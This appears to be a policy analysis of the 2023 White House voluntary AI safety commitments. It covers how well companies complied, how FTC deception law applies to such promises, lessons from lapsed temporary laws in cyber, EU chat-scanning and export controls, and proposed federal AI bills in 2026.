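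These results are a poor guide to the White House commitments, which set no penalty for breaking them and don't depend on what other companies do. The model also measures the collective good only by what the developers earn. In a disaster, the unsafe developer loses its winnings but nobody else is harmed, so more risk counts as acceptable than if the model included harm to the public.

The model has no legislature, so it can't show whether promises delay a law. In the low-risk range, however, replacing a promise that binds only its signatories with a rule that punishes every unsafe developer would make the group worse off. Someone who accepted the model's assumptions might therefore want the promise to continue instead of expiring.

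### Did the 2023 commitments delay a law?

Congress had not passed a national standard when President Trump called for one in December 2025, more than two years after the first companies signed, and it was still considering bills in 2026. The critics had warned of this, but there were other reasons to expect it. In July 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hoped to pass a broad AI framework within months, but Axios called getting any bipartisan bill to the president "incredibly difficult". If Bender was right that the White House turned to the companies because Congress was stuck, the lack of a law helped cause the commitments rather than resulting from them.

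Some early evidence suggests that the commitments helped legislators. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate subcommittee on September 12, 2023 that a framework proposed by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley was a strong step toward regulating AI, and his written testimony said that it built on the White House commitments (Smith, 2023). Blumenthal had called the commitments "insufficient without new laws" in July, so they clearly hadn't persuaded him to wait. But the framework was only a proposal, and Smith's testimony is weak evidence that the commitments helped produce legislation, because Microsoft had signed them and had an interest in what the law would say.

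The other senators Axios quoted also wanted Congress to act. Mark Warner, for example, asked President Biden to expand the commitments but wrote that responsibility for developing laws ultimately lay with Congress. But most of these senators already favored legislation. If the commitments caused a delay, it would more likely have come from undecided members, or from leaders with many other bills to schedule.

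Weak voluntary commitments could speed up legislation. Morar and Trivedi warned that toothless self-regulation would anger members of Congress and might lead to badly designed laws. The commitments also did not stop California from passing SB 53 in 2025.

Evidence from other fields supports the critics more than the American record on AI does. Böhringer and Rutherford write that campaigns for voluntary climate agreements led several developed countries to suspend plans for carbon dioxide taxes and other regulation. But those governments had plans to suspend, whereas Congress had no AI bill close to passing in July 2023. The social media cases are less clear, because Axios also attributes the failure of those bills to party disputes, a lack of interest from congressional leaders and heavy lobbying.

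The commitments may have taken some pressure off Congress, but its divisions in 2023 and President Trump's later opposition to strict regulation seem enough to explain why it passed no demanding law. Trump did want a federal standard, but a light one that would override state laws. A better test would compare bills on matters the commitments covered, such as red-teaming, with similar bills on matters they left out. If the first group made less progress, the critics would have a stronger case. Lobbying records could also show whether signatories cited their promises when asking legislators to wait.

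*Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* reports that voluntary environmental commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat of regulation. If the same is true of AI, a company whose promise makes legislation less likely also has less reason to keep that promise.

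## What holds companies to their promises while no law exists

The 2023 White House commitments have now run for more than three years with no federal law to replace them, so their value depends on whether companies keep them in the meantime. The earlier arithmetic on conditional measures assumed that companies always do. If there is instead a chance *d* each year that a company quietly stops, the promise's total value is *v*/(1 − δ(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)). With δ at 0.95 and *d* at 0.2, that is about 3.2*v* if the yearly chance of a law, *p*, is 0.1, and 3.9*v* if it is 0.02. The figures for a company certain to keep its promise were 6.9*v* and 14.5*v*. The timing of the law therefore affects the promise's value much less when companies are this likely to stop.

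### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

The fullest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored all 16 signatories on 30 indicators that use the commitments' own wording. A company scored 1 if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used documents available by December 31, 2024, about 17 months after the first companies signed, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The two scorers disagreed often for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

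The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%.

Companies did best on watermarking and records of origin, averaging 92.2%. Many passed only because they make no audio or image models and had nothing to mark. The eight that do make such models still averaged 83.9%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

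The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three met two of the three indicators. The study's results section puts the average at 22.9%, but only the 17% in its abstract fits the company scores. The next-lowest average was 34.4%, for the commitment on bounties for outsiders who find flaws, and half the companies scored zero on it.

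Results for single indicators varied even more:

| Indicator | Companies meeting it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the risks listed in the commitment | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
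| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

These scores measure what companies published, and only the commitment on public reports required them to publish anything. A developer might protect its weights well and not disclose how. It has commercial reasons to do both, since the weights are among its most valuable property and describing the defenses could help a thief. The 17% therefore probably understates what companies were doing. The low score for bounties is more worrying, because a bounty works only if outsiders know about it.

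The scoring was also generous because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also can't show whether companies would have done the same things without signing. To help answer that, Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report after six months on what they have done.

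The companies' own accounts were more favorable. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection gave details. All said they tested new systems internally and externally before release. That is compatible with the low score for red-teaming, since a company can test every model and still leave out some of the listed risks. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, said companies had kept their promise to publish a report with each major new system.

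### The law against deceiving consumers

Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has legal power over these promises, because it can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a company said or omitted something in a way likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that the point was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

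Four days after the first companies signed, the legal commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) argued that the FTC could apply this power to the White House commitments. The agency had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two programs for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. It had also challenged false claims to follow the advertising industry's own codes.

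According to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), the FTC can't formally issue fines for deception under this power. It can seek a court order to stop the practice, and it often reaches a long-term settlement that lets it monitor the company and fine it for later violations. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million over the FTC's allegation that it had broken an earlier settlement by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Every state also has a law against deceptive practices, so state attorneys general can bring similar cases.

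#### Does "intend" protect a company?

According to the 2023 commentary, the commitments contain "wiggle room", but the FTC considers implied claims as well as express ones, and the overall impression on an ordinary consumer. The word "intend" would be a poor defense for a company that kept advertising safety tests after it stopped running them, because it applies only to how long the commitments last, not to claims about what the company does now.

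The word "intend" helps a company much more if it openly announces that it is stopping. The FTC would have to show that the company never planned to continue, which is hard to prove, and nobody who has read the announcement would be misled about the company's future conduct. Deception law therefore does very little to discourage companies from publicly withdrawing a promise, though it does discourage them from abandoning one silently.

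Materiality, meaning whether a promise affects customers' decisions, may be a bigger obstacle than the wording. Few people choose a chatbot because its developer shares information about threats with competitors. A promise to test for dangerous abilities or report a model's limitations could matter more, especially to business customers. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes the agency's view that companies selling access to models must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". A company could reply that it made the 2023 commitments to the government, not to customers, but that reply is weaker for companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, which also published them on their own websites.

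#### The FTC's record on AI

The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over a broken AI safety commitment. Most of its AI cases have concerned exaggerated claims about products. Orrick's *FTC Targets Unfair or Deceptive AI Practices With Five New Enforcement Actions* (2024) describes several from that year, and Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* cites DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer. The closest precedents are privacy cases, such as those against GoodRx and BetterHelp for allegedly sharing data they had promised to keep confidential. Miller (2024) reports, however, that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, asked the FTC to act against OpenAI, partly over inadequate testing and risk management.

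Under President Trump, the FTC at first became less interested in AI. In December 2025 it set aside a settlement with Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, and a month later its head of consumer protection said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). But that August, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) found that the agency was still pursuing false statements about what AI products can do.

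One FTC proposal could make it riskier to keep a promise. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency suggested in July that a company might deceive users if, without adequate disclosure, it changed a model's outputs in areas such as hiring or lending so that the system departed from what users expected. A company that adjusted its model to reduce discrimination, a risk the 2023 commitments address, would have to be careful to say so. The law firm warns of significant uncertainty for companies with their own responsible-AI commitments.

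### The 2026 inquiries

The FTC's attitude changed after a series of safety incidents. On September 30, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) dates the start of the inquiry to that summer. On October 14 the FTC sent each company a document demand of more than 50 pages, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

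The FTC asked for marketing materials as well as incident records, so it can compare what the companies told customers with what happened, which is the core of a deception case. But the agency has not accused either company of breaking the law, and no public account of the inquiry mentions the 2023 commitments.

An FTC inquiry can be expensive even if it never leads to a case. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors on the day the FTC demanded testimony, said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It also warned that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which agreed on deadlines with these same companies under the 2026 accord. He could use deception law to hold signatories to that accord, or go easier on companies the administration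 likes. Companies can't be sure which he will do, so their legal risk depends on politics as well as on how well they keep their promises.

A group of state attorneys general went further than the FTC on October 14 and sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The case could show how courts treat a developer's general claims about safety, although it concerns what OpenAI told users, not what it promised the White House.

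The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that they match what the company tells Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The firm expects the new Democratic majorities to question developers about how they test models before release. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, so testifying about a voluntary commitment could create legal risk even if the commitment itself carries little.

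This is good advice for a client, but its effect on the public is mixed. Companies that follow it will make fewer promises they can't keep. They will probably also make fewer promises overall and word them more vaguely, which makes them harder to enforce and to compare with a later law.

### Whether the 2023 commitments are still in force

Wang and colleagues note that Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI did not undo the commitments. No signatory appears to have publicly withdrawn, but that is weak evidence that all sixteen still follow them.

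In March 2025, after Anthropic took the commitments off its website, Jack Clark said the company still followed them. His statement is still the clearest from a signatory since Trump took office. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the deleted pledges included sharing information on risks and researching bias, while pledges on AI-generated sexual images stayed up. According to People of Color in Tech, Clark said the removal was unintentional and the company was working on a fix.

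Anthropic's July 2026 version of the page describes practices that match most of the 2023 White House commitments, including internal and external red-teaming, bug bounties, a report with each new family of models, and research on discriminatory outputs. Notes under each topic link these practices to other agreements, such as the Seoul commitments, but not to the White House commitments. This omission proves little, because the notes in the November 2024 version also left out the White House commitments, even though the list at the end of that page included them.

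The entry on watermarking did change. In 2024 Anthropic said it was keeping up with the technology. By 2026 it was also "preparing for compliance with applicable laws by the relevant legal deadlines". A legal duty seems to be replacing the promise as the reason to act on watermarking, without the company needing to declare that anything had expired.

OpenAI's 2025 update on its summit promises doesn't settle whether the company still considers itself bound by the White House text.

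#### Promises that companies rewrote

Companies have been more open about changing the safety policies they wrote themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more dangerous. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that in May 2025 the company treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

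A deception case over the old wording would be weak because Anthropic had published the revision. But the promise had ended without a law, a trigger or anyone else's agreement. Anthropic revised the policy again in February 2026, saying the changes reflected its current understanding of AI. The following month, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described Anthropic as having removed "a core safety commitment".

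Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as "failing" on four of six tests of good governance, partly because the developers judge their own compliance and can revise the commitments on their own. These are one researcher's ratings, and he presents the wider patterns he finds as hypotheses. His test of accountability is whether outsiders can see what a company does, make it explain itself to a competent body, and impose consequences. Anthropic's published revisions help outsiders see what it does, but no outside body had to approve them.

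### Reputation, customers and rivals

Those with more trust in voluntary commitments can reply that companies have reasons to keep them that don't depend on regulators. The compliance study offers some support. Every signatory reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Customers want to know what a model can do, and a list of its capabilities is good advertising.

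Rivals may also help hold companies to their promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes guidance on safety frameworks, averaged 74.4% in the study, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. But four of the six founded the group the same month they signed the commitments, so they may already have been more careful. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that the business practices of early signatories in general fitted the commitments better from the start.

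Watermarking gives slightly better evidence. Six of the eight companies that make audio or image models help steer an industry coalition on content provenance, and all six got full marks on that commitment. A shared standard makes it easier to keep a promise and to notice who hasn't kept it. The other two companies, Apple and Stability AI, were outside the coalition. Apple scored zero, but the study's averages imply that Stability AI scored 75%, so membership isn't essential.

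The episode with Anthropic's website shows that reputation can influence a company, because a small watchdog group with no legal power prompted Anthropic to reaffirm the commitments in public. But the group could see the change because it was on a public page. It would have had no such way to notice if Anthropic had halved its red-teaming.

Former insiders doubt that such pressure affects work outsiders can't see. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that her time there taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". William Saunders said he resigned from OpenAI after it cut back his team, and David Evan Harris said the responsible-AI and civic integrity teams he worked on at Meta no longer existed. All three wanted regulation, and people who leave a company unhappily may not be typical of its staff. But they described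 budgets and staffing, which the compliance study could cover only if companies chose to publish them.

Competition can also push companies to break their promises. Customers can compare two models' abilities within minutes, but they can't easily tell which developer tested for more of the listed dangers. A company that skips some of those tests saves money and may release its model sooner. A rival that learns of this has a reason to do the same.

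## What happens when a temporary measure ends before its replacement

AI policy has few completed cases of a temporary measure expiring before its replacement arrived. The reporting thresholds in Executive Order 14110 ended early because a president revoked the order, not because they reached an expiry date. Three laws in neighboring fields did expire on a fixed date. They covered cyber threat data sharing in the United States, the scanning of private messages in the EU, and American export controls.

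### A cyber law renewed a few months at a time

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell each other and the government about attacks, for instance by passing on a sample of malicious code. Sharing is voluntary, but the act protects companies that do it from lawsuits over the sharing, from antitrust claims if they share with competitors, and from public-records requests for what they give the government. Congress set it to expire on September 30, 2025.

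The act expired that night, as the government's funding ran out. The lapse removed the legal protection for new sharing but didn't make sharing illegal. Banks had been exchanging threat data through an industry body since 1999, long before the act, and could continue at their own risk. A savings clause kept the protection for anything companies had shared before the deadline.

Congress revived the law on November 12, in the bill that ended the 43-day government shutdown, but only until January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for a few days when funding next ran out, and Congress then extended it to September 30. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives December 11 as the next expiry date, set by another stopgap funding bill. In early December, Congress still had not agreed on a longer renewal.

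Both the White House and industry have called for a more permanent solution for CISA 2015 (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Business groups want a ten-year renewal attached to the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

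Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much sharing fell in either lapse. Industry groups and federal officials warned that it would fall, but the effect is hard to observe because much of the sharing is private and a company that withholds information leaves no record. The longer lapse also coincided with a shutdown that sent many federal cyber staff home, so even a clear drop in reports to the government could have been caused by either the lapse or the shutdown.

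The short renewals may also do some harm. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State told The IT Nerd that they were "counterproductive". The September extension gave companies about ten weeks of certainty, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to build an automatic data-sharing system.

### Four months without permission to scan

EU privacy law generally bars communications services from inspecting messages without their users' consent. Until December 2020, this ban did not cover webmail and messaging apps, and some of them scanned for child sexual abuse material, often by comparing images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A change in the EU's telecoms rules then extended the ban to these services. Lawmakers did not pass an exemption for the scanning until July 2021.

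During that earlier gap, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for companies' reports, received about 58% fewer reports for EU jurisdictions, according to its *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). Facebook, then by far the largest source of reports, had switched off much of its scanning in Europe.

Lawmakers meant the 2021 exemption to last three years while they agreed on a permanent law. The European Commission proposed that law in May 2022, but it stalled, and in 2024 lawmakers extended the exemption to April 3, 2026. Parliament was ready to negotiate the permanent law by November 2023, but the national governments in the Council of the EU did not settle their position until two years later.

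In December 2025 the Commission asked to extend the exemption for another two years. The governments supported this without amendment, while Parliament wanted a narrower exemption that ended in August 2027. Talks collapsed on March 16, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Ten days later Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), and the exemption expired on April 3.

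#### The companies that carried on

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced the next day that they would keep scanning (Agence Europe, *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*). Meister (2026) reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that they relied on other legal grounds, such as the EU's Digital Services Act and their own terms of service. Tar (2026) reported in *Platforms face EU legal 'gray zone' to continue scanning* that lawyers thought this left the companies in a legal "gray area" and more exposed to lawsuits. TikTok had joined the four companies in asking for an extension but did not join their public promise to continue.

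Even organizations that wanted the exemption back disagreed about what the law allowed without it. NCMEC announced that platforms could no longer scan voluntarily. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, wrote in *EU Failure on Child Safety* that EU law did not explicitly prohibit scanning but left companies unsure how to do it lawfully.

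The best figures on the 2026 gap come from Germany. Before the deadline, the Federal Criminal Police Office warned that reports would fall drastically, and its president later told the press that they had fallen noticeably, according to osna.fm's *Niedersachsen Pushes for European Framework to Combat Online Child Abuse*. But the monthly counts that Meister published in June fell only slightly and stayed above 10,000. The police told him that the numbers regularly fluctuate and that they had found no concrete link to the end of the exemption.

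Those counts are better evidence than the president's remark, but they cover one country for less than three months. If a few large companies send most of the reports, smaller services could have stopped scanning without much effect on the total. The contrast with the 58% fall is probably due in large part to Facebook's parent company, Meta, continuing to scan this time.

#### The case for letting it end

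Critics of scanning see April 3 as the day normal privacy protection returned. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union accept part of their argument. In the preamble to the *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), the exemption that eventually replaced the old one, they acknowledge that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of every user of a service, and that permanent, indiscriminate monitoring interferes with the right to confidential communication. If so, the exemption is justified partly because it is short-lived, and each extension weakens that justification.

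Two weeks after the lapse, Germany's data protection authorities called on lawmakers to drop suspicionless scanning from the permanent law for good (Datenschutzkonferenz, *DSK appelliert an die Gesetzgebungsorgane der Europäischen Union*, 2026). Another objection is that scanning makes mistakes. Meister reports that nearly half of the material that reached the German police was irrelevant to any crime. The IWF replies that automated tools flag only suspicious content and that nobody sees the rest. This answers the fear that strangers are reading everyone's messages, but it doesn't help someone whose innocent family photo ends up with the police.

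Parliament's vote should not be read as a verdict against all scanning, since Parliament had backed a narrower extension two weeks earlier.

#### How the gap closed

The governments adopted their own text on July 2. At that stage of the EU's procedure, Parliament needed an absolute majority of 360 members to reject or change it, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). In March, an ordinary majority had been enough to block the extension. Parliament left most of the governments' text alone but excluded messages "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". The governments accepted the change on July 23, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026), and the exemption took effect on July 31.

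The gap had lasted nearly four months, and the new exemption does not cover it. The European Commission's *Opinion of the Commission* (2026) supports restoring legal certainty only "without retroactive effect". Companies that scanned during the gap therefore depend on whatever other legal grounds they can find. For future scanning, a company already using a scanning technology has up to eight months to finish consulting privacy regulators about it, provided it starts the consultation within one month and cooperates.

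The new exemption ends on April 3, 2028. Negotiators are still working on the permanent law.

### Seventeen years of emergency export controls

The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the Commerce Department require licenses for exports with both civilian and military uses, such as powerful computers and machine tools. Congress gave the act an end date and let it lapse several times, starting in 1983. The longest lapse began on August 20, 2001. The Senate passed a replacement that September, 85 to 14, but the House never did. Some lawmakers wanted to make exporting easier for American companies, while others feared that this would arm the country's rivals.

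Most exporters would have noticed little change. Three days before the act expired, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency, citing the expiry as part of the reason. He ordered the controls to continue under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Biden later used for his investment order. Bush and his successors renewed the emergency every year, and the Commerce Department kept issuing licenses under the same regulations.

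The substitute was weaker in several ways. Maximum fines for certain violations were lower for some years, until Congress raised the emergency act's civil penalty in 2007 to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The department's enforcement agents lost their statutory power to make arrests and carry firearms, and had to work as specially deputized US marshals. A research group also sued for licensing records, arguing that the confidentiality provision had expired with the rest of the original act. The government won on appeal in 2003, but until then exporters could not be sure that the commercial secrets they had given it would stay confidential.

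Congress finally passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the annual defense bill, which President Trump signed on August 13, 2018. The reform act has no expiry date, and a savings clause kept existing regulations and licenses in force, so the handover itself left no gap. The Commerce Department has since used it to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

### Continuity against pressure

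The lapse in the export control act caused the least disruption and lasted the longest. Presidents kept the controls going, so Congress could put off replacing the act for 17 years. Lawmakers acted much sooner when a lapse took away legal protection that companies wanted. They restored the cyber law after six weeks and the scanning exemption after four months.

In both of the faster cases, lawmakers passed another temporary measure instead of a lasting one, so their speed is weaker evidence for deadlines than it seems. The cyber law's revival also had little to do with cybersecurity, since Congress included it in the bill that reopened the government. Only export controls have a permanent successor, and no deadline forced Congress to pass it, because the president could have renewed the emergency for another year.

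A conditional expiry clause would have prevented all these lapses. The cyber law would have continued until Congress replaced it, and export controls would not have needed an emergency declaration. Lawmakers again gave the scanning exemption a fixed end date, even though, according to its preamble, the new version should last only as long as it takes to adopt and apply the permanent law. If the permanent law isn't ready by April 2028, they will have to negotiate another extension or accept another gap.

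Legislators who dislike a temporary measure lose much of their bargaining power under a conditional clause. Parliament got encrypted messages excluded because the governments needed a new law. France recorded its "serious concern" about the change, according to Council of the European Union (2026), and the Commission wanted more precise wording, but both supported restoring the exemption. If the old exemption had lasted until the permanent law arrived, governments that were happy with it could have waited. Parliament could not have repealed it alone, since it generally depends on the Commission to propose legislation.

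But a deadline gives the same power to anyone willing to let a measure expire, whatever their reason. Paul's demand concerns speech, and he can use the cyber law as leverage because so many other people want it renewed.

A small extension of the earlier arithmetic shows when a lapse might be worth its cost. Let the temporary measure be worth *v* a year and the permanent law *w*. Suppose the yearly chance of getting the permanent law is *p* if the temporary measure continues and *r* if it lapses. With δ again discounting each year of delay, letting the measure lapse is better only if:

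δ*w*(*r* − *p*) > *v*(1 − δ + δ*r*)

The left side reflects the benefit of getting the permanent law sooner, and the right side reflects the loss of the temporary measure in the meantime. With δ at 0.95 and *p* at 0.1, the lapse has to raise the yearly chance of a law from 10% to more than 25% if the permanent law is worth twice as much as the temporary measure, or to more than about 14% if it is worth five times as much.

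The calculation assumes that the measure stays lapsed until the permanent law arrives, which is harsher than what happened in the cyber and scanning cases. Still, neither case gives much reason to think that a lapse makes a permanent law two and a half times as likely. The formula also shows why people disagree so sharply about scanning. Someone who thinks scanning does more harm than good gives *v* a negative value, so for them the lapse is a gain even if it brings the permanent law no closer.

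### Promises that companies would rather drop

The lesson carries over to AI commitments only in part, because the cyber law and the scanning exemption gave companies protection they wanted. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) lists banks and utilities among the industries seeking to extend the cyber law's protection through 2035. The 2023 White House commitments instead give companies extra work. If they had expired on a fixed date in 2025, the signatories would have had much less reason to lobby for renewal, and some might have welcomed the end. A deadline would therefore have put less pressure on Congress than it did in the cyber case, so less is lost by using a conditional clause instead.

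Export controls are a closer match to AI commitments because they restrict what companies can do. They stayed in force after their original statute lapsed because presidents wanted to keep them and had another statute to rely on. A voluntary AI commitment has no such statute, so if it expired too early, the government could only ask the companies to promise again.

The four companies that kept scanning offer some encouragement, since they continued a voluntary safety practice when stopping would have been legally safer. But they had already built the systems and would have faced public anger for switching them off. They were also still responsible for removing illegal content under the Digital Services Act. An AI developer that quietly cut back its tests for bias would face much less pressure.

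A conditional clause also prevents only the formal lapse of a commitment. Companies may still stop keeping it while they wait for a law that, like Canada's, never passes. When the cyber law lapsed, everyone affected knew the date, and business groups campaigned to renew it. If a company stops red-teaming while its commitment is formally still in force, there is no expiry date to report and no lapsed commitment to campaign to renew.

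## When the new law covers less than the promise it replaces

If Congress passes a law on frontier AI, some of the 2023 White House commitments could end even where the law requires less than the companies promised, because the expiry sentence requires only that the two cover "substantially the same issues". The same law could also stop states from enforcing their own rules, so the public might lose the protection of both a company's promise and a state law. Two House proposals from 2026 show how this could happen. But the danger is easy to overstate, because the more recent proposal is stricter than California's law on several points.

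### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted comments before formally introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The 269-page draft covered jobs and education as well as safety. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, its main requirements for large developers were to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, hire a licensed outside organization to check it twice a year, and report safety incidents.

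For three years, the draft would also have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). This is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, with a fixed-date sunset.

Seven weeks later Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues who had backed the draft introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representative Scott Peters, one of the four, presented it as the better bill that the comments on the draft had produced, in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the duties grow with the size of the company:

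- Every such developer must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also register, publish and follow a risk framework, and hire an auditor every year to check whether it did follow it.
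- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years, must also retain a licensed verification organization. The auditor checks whether the company kept to its framework, while the verification organization judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

The bill differs from the draft most sharply on state law. It displaces fewer state laws, but permanently.

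| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years | Over $500 million annual revenue |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside checks | Twice a year | Yearly audit; for very large developers, also an assessment at least every six months | None required |
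| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million per day | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation |
| State laws displaced | Those on developing AI models | Those on disclosure, auditing and incident reports about catastrophic risk | – |
| End of preemption | After three years | No end date | – |

The bill would also limit the federal government. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and the final order that follows would lapse after 90 unless the secretary makes a new finding. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground in any other way. The administration has already made Anthropic suspend access to one model. To do so again because of an imminent catastrophe, it would have to use this procedure.

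### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had enacted neither proposal by early December. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will die, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

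The Senate made no more progress. On September 29, the day the companies signed the Joint Commitment at the White House, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Warner's office said Senator Ted Cruz objected, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Because no vote took place, there is little indication of how many senators supported the bill. Warner said he would keep pushing it, but he expected Congress to be away until after the November elections.

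Cruz was negotiating a separate bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that same day that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the committee could take up a bill only in the session after the election. In mid-September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Both chambers were therefore considering preemption, even in bills that would impose demanding federal duties.

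### Three promises against the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would replace some of the 2023 promises much better than others. The promises on outside testing, model weight security and content labeling show most of that variation.

#### Outside testing

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer must explain in its framework how it uses a third party to assess whether a model might cross the company's risk thresholds and whether the safeguards work. The developer must follow that framework or face a fine. Very large developers would also have to give their verification organization access to staff, systems and unredacted records, far more than the companies offered in 2023.

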